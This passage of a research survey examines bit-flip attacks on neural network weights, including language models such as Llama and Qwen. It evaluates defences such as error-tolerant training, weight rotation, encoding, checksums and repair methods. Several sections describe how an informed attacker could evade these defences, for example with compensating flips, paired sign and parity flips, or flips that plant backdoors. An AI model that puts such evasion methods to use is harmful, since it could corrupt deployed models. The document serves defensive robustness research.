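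Neither argument applies to the error tolerance of ordinary networks. They are trained without bit errors, so nothing discourages them from relying on a few weights that random flips seldom hit.

### Other datasets

The benefit varied between MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and TinyImageNet. The clipping limit was 0.05 for MNIST and 0.1 for TinyImageNet.

| Data | Training | No flips | 80 flips | 160 flips | 240 flips | 320 flips |
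|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0.37 | 91.08 | 91.08 | 91.08 | 91.08 |
| MNIST | Clipping | 0.38 | 85.09 | 88.81 | 90.11 | 90.26 |
| MNIST | Clipping and random errors (20%) | 0.39 | 10.13 | 69.90 | 81.16 | 81.94 |
| MNIST | Clipping and chosen flips (240) | 0.31 | 11.58 | 28.34 | 41.66 | 71.16 |
| TinyImageNet | Ordinary | 36.77 | 99.70 | 99.78 | 99.78 | 99.78 |
| TinyImageNet | Clipping | 37.42 | 54.47 | 82.94 | 96.37 | 99.47 |
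| TinyImageNet | Clipping and random errors (1%) | 42.30 | 58.11 | 76.74 | 99.94 | 99.51 |
| TinyImageNet | Clipping and chosen flips (160) | 37.83 | 52.91 | 61.06 | 97.73 | 99.58 |

On MNIST, clipping alone gave almost no protection. Adding random bit errors during training lowered the classification error after 80 chosen flips from 85.09% to 10.13%. The training used a bit error rate of 20%, at which about 83% of the weights have at least one wrong bit at any moment. A network can tolerate that much damage because MNIST is a simple task. Even with this training, 160 chosen flips raised the error to 69.90%.

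Training on chosen flips was clearly better on MNIST, unlike on CIFAR-10. When Stutz and colleagues trained with class-directed attacks, picking a new random class each time, the error at 160 flips was only 19.44%. They suspect training on chosen flips gained less on CIFAR-10 because clipping already worked well there and training became too hard when more flips were allowed.

On TinyImageNet, the network trained on random errors did slightly worse than the clipped one at 80 flips, with an error of 58.11% against 54.47%. Its error without any flips was already almost five points higher. The 80 flips added 15.8 points to its error and 17.1 points to the clipped network's, so training on random errors reduced the damage slightly, but by less than it raised the initial error. At 160 flips, the network trained on random errors had the lower error, and by 240 flips none of the networks was usable.

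### How far to trust the worst case

Testing with a weak attack can overstate how well hardening against random errors protects a network from chosen flips. When Stutz and colleagues ran CIFAR-10 tests with 320 flips, the measured error depended heavily on which version of the attack they used.

| Training | Any layer, no chosen class | Any layer, chosen class | Last layer only | First layer only |
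|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.54 | 91.18 | 91.18 | 89.06 |
| Clipping | 24.04 | 35.20 | 35.86 | 60.76 |
| Clipping and chosen flips (160) | 10.01 | 20.20 | 26.22 | 12.33 |

The attack in the first column failed on the ordinary network, so clipping would appear to make a network more vulnerable if this were the only attack run. The attack also missed much worse flips in the clipped network. It could target any layer, so it could have flipped the same first-layer bits that raised the error to 60.76%.

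Progressive bit search was even more misleading for the network trained on random errors. It needed an average of 2,253 flips to raise the error above 90%, whereas the projected-gradient attack raised it to 80.36% with 640. A stronger search might need even fewer. This happened with another defence, a ResNet-20 with one-bit weights. Its designers reported that breaking it would take 541 flips, but a class-directed attack later broke it with 35.

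There is little independent evidence on whether hardening against random errors protects against chosen flips. Chitsaz, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Training DNNs Resilient to Adversarial and Random Bit-Flips by Learning Quantization Ranges*, also aim to protect against both, by learning the range of the weights during training. They report a consistently better trade-off between accuracy and memory energy, but that result concerns random errors. A convincing replication would attack networks hardened only against random errors, using newer methods such as choosing which sign bits to flip in a single pass.

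### Shared weak points in a language model

Random failures and chosen attacks can also depend on the same few bits, in which case one remedy should help against both. *Rotated Robustness* found such a case in OPT-125M, the language model that failed in 26 of 500 trials with random flips. It replayed the flips from some of the failed trials separately and found that single flips were enough to cause the collapse.

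The damaging flips it traced were random, but they hit the kind of bit that an attacker looks for. They were in weights that multiply the same input, channel 706 of one layer. That channel reaches a magnitude of about 6, while those around it mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2. Changing a weight by a given amount therefore disturbs the output about 30 times as much there as in a neighbouring channel.

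*Rotated Robustness* spreads the large input over many channels and adjusts the weights to match, so that the layer computes the same result apart from rounding. A value of 6 spread evenly over 768 channels becomes about 0.2 in each. With this change, none of the models tested failed in 1,000 trials with random flips. Under progressive bit search, eight models withstood at least as many chosen flips with this change as with any other defence compared.

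This involves no training, so it is not hardening by random errors. But it suggests that a method's effect on the few critical bits matters more than whether its designers intended it for random errors or attacks.

### Flat minima and two kinds of curvature

Another approach to robustness is to make the loss less sensitive to any change in the weights. Training ends near a minimum, where every small change raises the loss. The loss rises slightly around a flat minimum and steeply around a sharp one. Whether flatness helps against an attacker depends on how one measures flatness.

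The Hessian, H, is a square table with one row and one column per weight. The entry Hᵢⱼ gives the rate at which the gradient for weight i changes as weight j increases. For a small change d in a single weight, the earlier approximation to the rise in loss was ½Hd². If each weight i changes by dᵢ, it becomes

rise in loss ≈ ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ dᵢ dⱼ

Suppose the changes are random and independent, with a mean of zero and a variance of s². For two different weights, the product dᵢdⱼ averages zero. For a weight multiplied by itself, it averages s². Only the diagonal entries of the table remain, and their sum is called the trace:

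expected rise from a random change ≈ ½ s² × trace(H)

The worst change depends on a different number. Every Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions along which the loss curves independently, and the curvature along each one is an eigenvalue. The trace is also the sum of all the eigenvalues. A change of length r does the most harm along the direction with the largest eigenvalue, λ:

rise from the worst change ≈ ½ r² × λ

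A random change to N weights has a length of about s√N. The worst change of that length raises the loss N × λ / trace(H) times as much as a random one does on average, which is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of H to the average eigenvalue.

The next table applies the formulas to three invented networks with a million weights each. The variance is one millionth, so s is 0.001 and the length of the change is 1.

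| Network | Curvature in the 10 steepest directions | Curvature in the others | Trace | Rise, random change | Rise, worst change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.001 | 2,000 | 0.001 | 50 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 50 |
| C | 1 | 0.001 | 1,010 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

In network A, the worst change is 50,000 times as harmful as a random one. Networks B and C are both twice as robust to random changes as A, so a test with random noise could hardly distinguish B from C. Against the worst change, B is no more robust than A, while C is 100 times more robust. Lowering the trace therefore always helps against small random changes, but it helps against an attacker only if it also lowers the largest eigenvalues.

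An attacker with a dozen flips can rarely follow the steepest direction, because that usually requires changing many weights. Within this approximation, the worst-case formula gives an upper limit on the damage from flips that produce a weight change with a total length of r.

### Why a sign-bit flip can escape the approximation

The curvature formulas hold only close to the minimum, but a sign-bit flip changes a weight by a large amount. In the earlier 8-bit example, the flip changed a weight by 0.64, more than 25 times its original size.

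The loss may rise much faster at that distance than the curvature at the bottom suggests. Suppose that changing one weight by d raises the loss by 100d⁴. The curvature at d = 0 is zero, so the curvature formula predicts no harm from any change. A rounding error of 0.0025 raises the loss by only about four billionths, but a change of 0.64 raises it by almost 17, several times the loss of a network that guesses at random among ten classes.

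The approximation can also overstate the damage, since the output of a ReLU unit cannot fall below zero however much a weight changes. Flipping the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight can change its value to 10³⁶, and curvature at the minimum is practically useless for predicting the effect of such a large change. Random bit error training avoids this problem because it measures the loss with full-sized flips applied.

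### Sharpness-aware training

Sharpness-aware minimisation, which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

minimise over w: max L(w + d), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ρ

Here ‖d‖ is the length of the change and ρ is a small radius. At each step, the method computes the gradient g and temporarily moves the weights to w + ρg/‖g‖, approximately the worst point in the neighbourhood. It computes a second gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. This is meant to improve accuracy on new data. *Sharpness-Aware Training for Free* notes that networks in flatter regions tend to generalise better, and that the largest eigenvalue can measure sharpness.

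The objective has the same form as that of adversarial bit error training, but the changes it makes to the weights are much smaller. A common radius is 0.05, shared among all the weights. The sign flip described above moves a single weight nearly 13 times that distance.

Some engineers have used sharpness-aware training against hardware faults. *FlatENN* (2023) studied quantised networks in which most activations are zero, a design that saves computation. Under bit flips and stuck-at faults (cells that always read 0 or always read 1), these networks were up to 11.13% less accurate than standard ones. The paper attributes this gap to sharper minima and proposes sharpness-aware training as a remedy. *SAMSON* (Mordido, Henwood and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to noise in energy-saving chips. Both papers deal with faults and noise, so their results do not show whether flatness protects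 against chosen flips.

Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a more thorough test in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*. They trained a small 32-bit MNIST network in several ways and flipped every bit of its 21,840 parameters, one at a time. They counted a parameter as erratic if flipping one of its bits reduced accuracy by more than a tenth.

| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Erratic parameters | Share (%) |
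|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.73 | 10,544 | 48.27 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 97.15 | 10,621 | 48.63 |
| HERO, built for small bounded changes | 98.27 | 10,274 | 47.04 |
| Hessian-aware training | 98.66 | 8,482 | 38.83 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation did not help. This is weaker evidence against flatness than it looks, because the method did not make these networks flatter by the study's measure. The average trace on MNIST was 134 with sharpness-aware minimisation and 124 with ordinary training, a difference well within the spread between networks.

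The method that Pranto and colleagues propose adds the trace to the loss, so that training lowers both. Computing the full Hessian would take far too long, but there is a shortcut. Fill a vector v with random entries of 1 and −1 and compute

Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ vᵢ vⱼ

Each diagonal entry counts once because vᵢ² is always 1, and the off-diagonal entries cancel on average, which leaves the trace. The calculation needs only two rounds of differentiation. Training with it reduced the average trace from 124 to 87 on MNIST and from about 3,800 to 2,700 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 networks took about ten times as much computation to train as usual. For ResNet-50, limiting the calculation to the last few layers reduced this to 1.18 times the usual amount.

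With fewer erratic parameters, a random bit flip is about a fifth less likely to do damage. This does little to stop an attacker, who needs only one such parameter and still has 8,482 to choose from. Flatness probably doesn't explain how a network survives a weight of 10³⁶, so the training may have changed something else, such as how often ReLU sets the enlarged sum to zero.

Pranto and colleagues also ran progressive bit search on ImageNet classifiers. The number of flips needed to reduce accuracy to 0.1% rose from 13 to 31 for ResNet-18 and from 11 to 29 for ResNet-50. This suggests that lowering the trace can help against chosen flips as well as random ones. But they reported only one count for each network, and Rakin and colleagues had found that the count for one network ranged from 8 to 31 depending on the images used. Pranto and colleagues also did not try a class-directed attack,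 which found far more damaging flips in tests by Stutz and colleagues. Even 31 flips is few compared with the hundreds that a clipped CIFAR-10 network withstood, although the networks and tasks differ.

Newer methods fit the neighbourhood to the size of real flips. *FAT-RABBIT* combines fault-aware training with a form of sharpness-aware minimisation modified for large bitwise changes. Tran argues in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Directly on the Boolean Hypercube* that small continuous changes misrepresent the loss of a network whose weights can only be −1 or 1. Tran's method replaces the radius ρ with a limit of k flipped bits and searches greedily for the worst set of flips. It is meant to improve accuracy on new data, but its objective is almost the same as that of adversarial bit error training.

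## Defences aimed at chosen flips

A chosen-flip attack works only if a single flip can change a weight a lot, a few weights have most of the influence, the attacker can reach those weights, and nobody repairs the damage in time. Each defence tries to remove one of these conditions. Some, such as clipping and training on random errors, make the network withstand more flips. Others, such as error-correcting memory, leave the network as fragile as before but check that its weights haven't changed. An attacker who knows about a defence can adjust the search for bits to flip to get around it, but several of the tests below used attacks designed for unprotected networks.

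### Binary weights

A binary network stores each weight as one bit, which stands for 1 or −1 times a shared scale, so a flip cannot turn a weight near zero into the largest in its layer. In *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack*, He, Rakin and colleagues (2020) trained a binary ResNet-20 and attacked it with progressive bit search. Reducing its CIFAR-10 accuracy below 11% took 541 flips, 19.3 times as many as for the ordinary network. For VGG-11, the factor was 480. They also tried piecewise clustering, which pulls the weights towards two values without forcing them there.

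Rakin and colleagues then used the class-directed attacks of *T-BFA* on all three versions of ResNet-20. The table gives the average number of flips.

| Weights | Accuracy before (%) | Every image to one class | One class redirected | One class redirected, others protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 91.9 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 8-bit, clustered | 91.3 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 8.6 |
| Binary | 88.2 | 35.5 | 17 | 16 |

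Binary weights still helped, since sending every image to one class took about seven times as many flips in the binary network as in the 8-bit one. But changing the attack reduced the number of flips needed about fifteenfold for the binary network and only about fivefold for the 8-bit one, so much of the original advantage came from a search that worked poorly on binary weights. Clustering made almost no difference to the one-class attack, and binary weights lowered accuracy by 3.7 points.

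Galil and colleagues attacked a binary ResNet-18 with their sign flips. One flip had almost no effect, but three removed 61% of its accuracy and five removed 90%. The attack ranks weights by size, but this network's weights differ mainly in sign, so it is unclear how the attack selected its targets. It may have used shared scales or layers kept at higher precision.

Another defence multiplies all the stored weights by a constant c and divides by c when the network runs. This shrinks any error that adds a fixed amount to a stored weight by a factor of c. But reversing the sign of a floating-point weight θ changes the stored value from cθ to −cθ, which becomes −cθ/c = −θ in use, the same error as in an unprotected network. Galil and colleagues confirmed that this defence had no effect on their attack.

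### Spreading the influence of large inputs

*Rotated Robustness* leaves the size of each flip alone and reduces the influence of the weight it hits. A layer of a language model multiplies a row of inputs x by a table of weights W. The defence inserts an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects the inputs without changing their overall length:

xW = (xQ)(QᵀW)

The owner computes QᵀW once and stores it in place of W, and the model applies Q to its inputs as it runs. The output stays the same because QQᵀ is the identity matrix.

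The basic operation mixes two channels with values a and b:

(a, b) → ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2)

If a is 6 and b is 0, both become about 4.24. Each repeat of the step with further channels doubles the number of channels that share the value and divides each share by √2. After nine rounds, 512 channels each hold about 0.27. The method first measures the largest value in each channel on sample text, then mixes the channels with large values most thoroughly.

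The choice of channels matters. After 100 chosen flips, the perplexity of Llama-2-7B stayed at 5.31 when the paper selected channels by size, but rose to about 181,000 when it assigned the same amount of mixing to channels at random.

The table covers 1,000 random-flip trials per model at a bit error rate of 0.03%. A trial again counts as a failure if perplexity exceeds 100.

| Model | Average flips per trial | Failures without the defence | Highest perplexity without | Highest perplexity with |
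|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 859,000 | 0.2% | 226 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 0.1% | 153 | 12.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 0.1% | 934 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 3.4% | 32,500 | 8.4 |

Neither Llama model failed with the defence, but each failed only once without it, so this is weak evidence that the defence works. The drop in their highest perplexity is better evidence.

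Progressive bit search raised perplexity above 100 in the eight unprotected models after 2 to 18 flips. With the defence, OPT-125M withstood 78 flips and Qwen2.5-0.5B withstood 98, while the other six models stayed below that level for all 100 flips tested. After 100 flips, Qwen2.5-7B also scored close to normal on three question-answering tests.

QuaRot, a rotation method designed to make low-precision models more accurate, did equally well under random flips. On five of the eight models, it also stayed below the threshold throughout the search. It had an advantage over an unprotected model even though it was not designed to resist bit flips.

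The rotation adds 0.1% to 0.6% to the model's storage. On an Nvidia H200, processing a prompt took 5% to 14% longer, and generating each token took 0.5% to 10% longer.

### An attacker who knows the rotation

The search had access to the rotated weights and their gradients, but not to the details of the defence. A separate test assumed an attacker with full knowledge. It took three flips that each ruin an unprotected model and counted the bits an attacker must change to cause the same error after rotation.

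| Model | Perplexity before and after the single flip | Bits needed after rotation | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 25 → 2,480 | 1,906 | 512 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.1 → 428,000 | 6,133 | 2,048 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.2 → 21,800 | 12,197 | 4,095 |

The paper does not present these as the minimum numbers of flips, and an attacker could probably manage with far fewer. In OPT-125M, each of the 512 mixed channels carries about 1/23 of the original large value. The attacker could therefore disturb an output about as much as the original flip did by flipping the sign bits of about 23 of the matching weights, chosen so that they all push that output in the same direction. The same estimate gives 45 flips for Qwen2.5-7B and 64 for Llama-2-7B.

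This calculation ignores the other channels and any change in the step size, and the paper did not test such an attack. Progressive search could easily miss it, because it evaluates flips one at a time and each flip in this attack would do little alone. The 12,197 bits for Llama-2-7B are therefore weaker evidence about security than the 100 flips that the model withstood, and even those came from only one kind of search.

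The defence also covers only the 8-bit weights of the model's linear layers. Its tests excluded flips in scale factors, normalisation values, word embeddings and the stored description of the rotation. Attacks on scale factors and other high-precision numbers already work in image classifiers, so an attacker who finds the rotated weights too difficult to exploit could target those numbers instead.

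### Guarding selected bits

If only a few bits are critical, a network's owner could protect only those. Galil and colleagues propose storing several copies of the most vulnerable sign bits and taking a majority vote, or covering just those bits with an error-correcting code. They ranked the weights with their own attack and tested the protection with progressive bit search. The table gives the average share of accuracy lost when the search could make up to ten flips.

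| Network | No protection | About 0.001% of weights guarded | About 1% guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.9% | 58.8% (100 weights) | 0.0% (100,000) |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 39.1% (250) | 1.3% (250,000) |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.9% | 99.8% (30) | 44.3% (30,000) |
| Vision transformer | 82.3% | 40.5% (900) | 0.2% (900,000) |

Guarding a hundred weights in ResNet-18 reduced the damage by about a third, less than the halving that the paper claims. Guarding 1% of the weights stopped the attack on three networks, but MobileNet-V2 still lost almost half its accuracy, although the paper describes the attack as nullified on every model. For ResNet-50, two more copies of 250,000 sign bits add only about 60 kilobytes to the 25 megabytes of 8-bit weights, though the system must also record which weights the copies belong to.

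The paper does not describe a test in which the attacker knows which bits are guarded. Such an attacker would exclude those bits from the search and use every flip on the most damaging of the rest. The result for ResNet-18 suggests that the paper's search did not exclude them. The ten most damaging flips among the other 99% of the weights would very likely reduce accuracy at least slightly, so the search may have wasted its flips on guarded bits.

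Earlier attacks suggest that an attacker can find other damaging bits when the best ones are protected. Yao and colleagues ruined several networks when they could flip only about 9% of the bits, and Guo and colleagues still found critical flips in Llama3.1-8B after excluding the matrix that held many of them. If the owner guards only the sign bit of an 8-bit weight, an attacker can flip the next bit instead, which moves the weight by 64 steps, half as far as flipping the sign bit would.

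Selective protection depends on how well the network withstands flips in the bits left unprotected. A fair test would limit the attacker's search to those bits and report how many flips a successful attack needs.

### Encoding the weights

*DeepNcode* replaces the usual binary form of each weight with a codeword, which is a longer string of bits. Most strings of that length are not valid codewords, so a stray flip produces a string that the decoder can detect as invalid. To change a weight without leaving an invalid string, an attacker has to flip several bits to turn one codeword into another.

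The method assigns codewords according to what attackers usually do. In ordinary 4-bit storage, 7 is 0111 and −1 is 1111, so flipping the sign bit turns one into the other. In the 7-bit code, 7 becomes 0111001 and −1 becomes 1000110, which differ in all seven positions. The code for 8-bit weights uses 12 to 14 bits, and a sign-bit change then requires 12 or 13 flips.

For an 8-bit ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the 12-bit code raised the average number of flips in progressive bit search from 19 to 223. The paper calculated the second figure by taking the weight changes from attacks on the ordinary network and counting how many flips the same changes would need in the code. It did not attack the encoded network, and an attacker who knows the code can look for different weight changes that need fewer flips.

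The paper's own 4-bit code shows how much this could save.

| Change to the weight | Size in steps | Flips in ordinary storage | Flips in the 7-bit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to −1 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 7 to −8 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| 0 to −8 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 0 to −7 | 7 | 2 | 3 |

Changing 7 to −8 is the largest change possible for a 4-bit weight, and it takes fewer flips with the code than before. Moving a zero weight to −7 instead of −8 does nearly as much damage and takes three flips instead of seven. The code guarantees that every change takes at least three flips, so it does provide protection, but the improvement is probably closer to threefold than sevenfold. The 12-bit code also guarantees a minimum of three flips.

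Galil and colleagues describe an attack that searches for the nearest codeword whose value has the opposite sign. The attacker needs to see how altered strings decode, but doesn't need to know the code in advance.

The encoding increases memory use by 50% to 75% for 8-bit weights and by 75% to 125% for 4-bit weights. Decoding a 4-bit ResNet-20 before every image adds about 37% to the running time. *DeepNcode* suggests decoding less often, since Rowhammer is slow. At the paper's assumed rate of about 0.31 flips per second, an attack needing 36 flips would take almost two minutes, so a check every few seconds would catch it partway through. However, the check must run while a codeword is only partly changed, because decoding cannot detect the change once the attacker has reached another valid codeword.

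### Decoys and moving targets

NeuroPots lures gradient-based searches towards weights that it monitors. As *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) describes it, the owner enlarges the outputs of selected "honey neurons", which moves the weights connected to them up an attacker's ranking. If those weights change, the system replaces them with clean copies. Because it checks so few weights, it adds less than 10% to the running time and at most 1.3% to memory, according to *DeepNcode*. Altering the neurons also lowers the network's accuracy slightly.

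This defence detects only attackers who target the decoy neurons. An attacker who knows the scheme could look for neurons with suspiciously large outputs and avoid them. Flipping random bits in a network's biases, as Abumandour and colleagues did, would avoid the decoys even if the attacker didn't know about them.

Aegis, another scheme that *DeepNcode* summarises, adds a complete classifier after each layer and randomly picks which one the network stops at for its output. Flips chosen to change one classifier's output may then have no effect on another's. This reduced attack success rates to between a fifth and a tenth of their previous level, but small networks needed more than three times as much space.

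DNN-Defender moves data around within memory so that an attacker cannot keep hitting the intended bits. *DeepNcode* reports that this makes a chosen-flip attack no more effective than a random one, with some loss of speed and some extra chip area. An ordinary 8-bit network's tolerance of random errors then helps protect it, because the attacker can no longer choose which bits to flip. The same defence would do less for a 32-bit network, which tolerates far fewer random flips.

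### Checksums

A checksum is a short number that is computed from a block of data and changes if the data changes. RADAR divides the weights into groups, stores a two-bit checksum for each, and recomputes the checksums while the network runs. If a checksum doesn't match its stored value, RADAR suppresses the whole group. With 512 weights per group, the checksums for ResNet-18 take up only about 5.6 kilobytes. *DeepNcode* reports a detection rate of 96.1% for RADAR, with less than 1% extra computation.

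An attacker who knows the scheme can defeat it with one additional flip. If the checksum depends on the sum of the weights, one flip can subtract 128 from a weight while another adds 128 to a second weight in the same group, leaving the checksum unchanged. *Rotated Robustness* used compensating flips to reproduce its three catastrophic errors and needed only two bits for each. The attacker could also change the stored checksum, so RADAR must keep it in secure on-chip memory.

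RADAR's repair method, meant for a few chosen flips, also did badly under many random errors. At a bit error rate of 0.03%, about 70% of groups of 512 weights contain at least one flip, and suppressing so many groups ruins the model. All four language models failed in all 1,000 trials with RADAR, whereas the worst of them failed in 3.4% without any defence.

Checking the weights can slow down language models. In the same tests on an H200, RADAR added 2% to 5% to the time for reading a prompt, but up to 131% to the time for writing a token. The system has to check all the weights in both cases. Reading a long prompt takes so much computation that the check adds little to the total time, but writing one token takes much less.

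*DeepNcode* reports that HASHTAG, which compares a hash of the network with a stored one, detected every attack tested on ResNet-18, using 1.8 kilobytes and 0.01% extra computation. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 would rule out compensating flips, because nobody knows how to change the data without changing the hash. The attacker would then have to alter the stored hash, corrupt data the hash doesn't cover, or do the damage between two checks. This protection does not depend on how fragile the network is.

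Vision transformers can check their weights for bit flips without using more memory. One scheme that Karamat and colleagues describe replaces the lowest bit of each weight with a parity bit, set so that the weight has an even number of ones. A single flip makes that number odd, and the system then sets the weight to zero. This kept accuracy above 85% at a random error rate of 0.002%. But if an attacker flips both the sign bit and the parity bit of the same weight, the number stays even and the check misses the change.

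### Finding and repairing the damage

*BitFlipScope* deals with flips that have already occurred in a language model. If the owner has a clean copy, the method runs both models on the same text to find the first block where their intermediate values differ. It then compares hashes of a few groups of weights in that block and restores the groups that changed from the clean copy. Karamat and colleagues argue that comparing or reloading every weight is often impractical for a large model because moving so much data takes too long. Where reloading is possible, though, it removes any flip without the owner having to find it.

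Without a clean copy, the method has to diagnose the damaged model on its own. Each block of a transformer adds a correction F(h) to the values h it receives. The method multiplies that correction by a factor α:

new values = h + α · F(h)

The method tries eight values of α between 0.6 and 1.4 for each block and adds up the absolute changes in the loss. This takes 256 measurements for a model with 32 blocks. If one block's total is far above the median, the method treats that block as faulty and reduces its contribution.

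Scaling blocks and measuring the change in loss can identify the faulty block but not the faulty weight, and scaling a block down also weakens whatever it still does correctly. The test could also flag a healthy block. Some early blocks produce the massive activations that the rest of the model depends on, so scaling them might change the loss sharply even without a fault.

LM-Fix, an earlier method, checks for damage by running one fixed test input through the model and comparing the result with a stored one. Its memory overhead is up to 5%. Karamat and colleagues point out that the test input may not activate every part of the model, so an attacker who knows the input could choose flips that don't change the result.

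Subtle attacks cause similar trouble for *BitFlipScope* when it has no clean copy. A flip that plants a backdoor or changes the answers to a few questions hardly affects the loss on ordinary text, so scaling the altered block may reveal nothing unusual.
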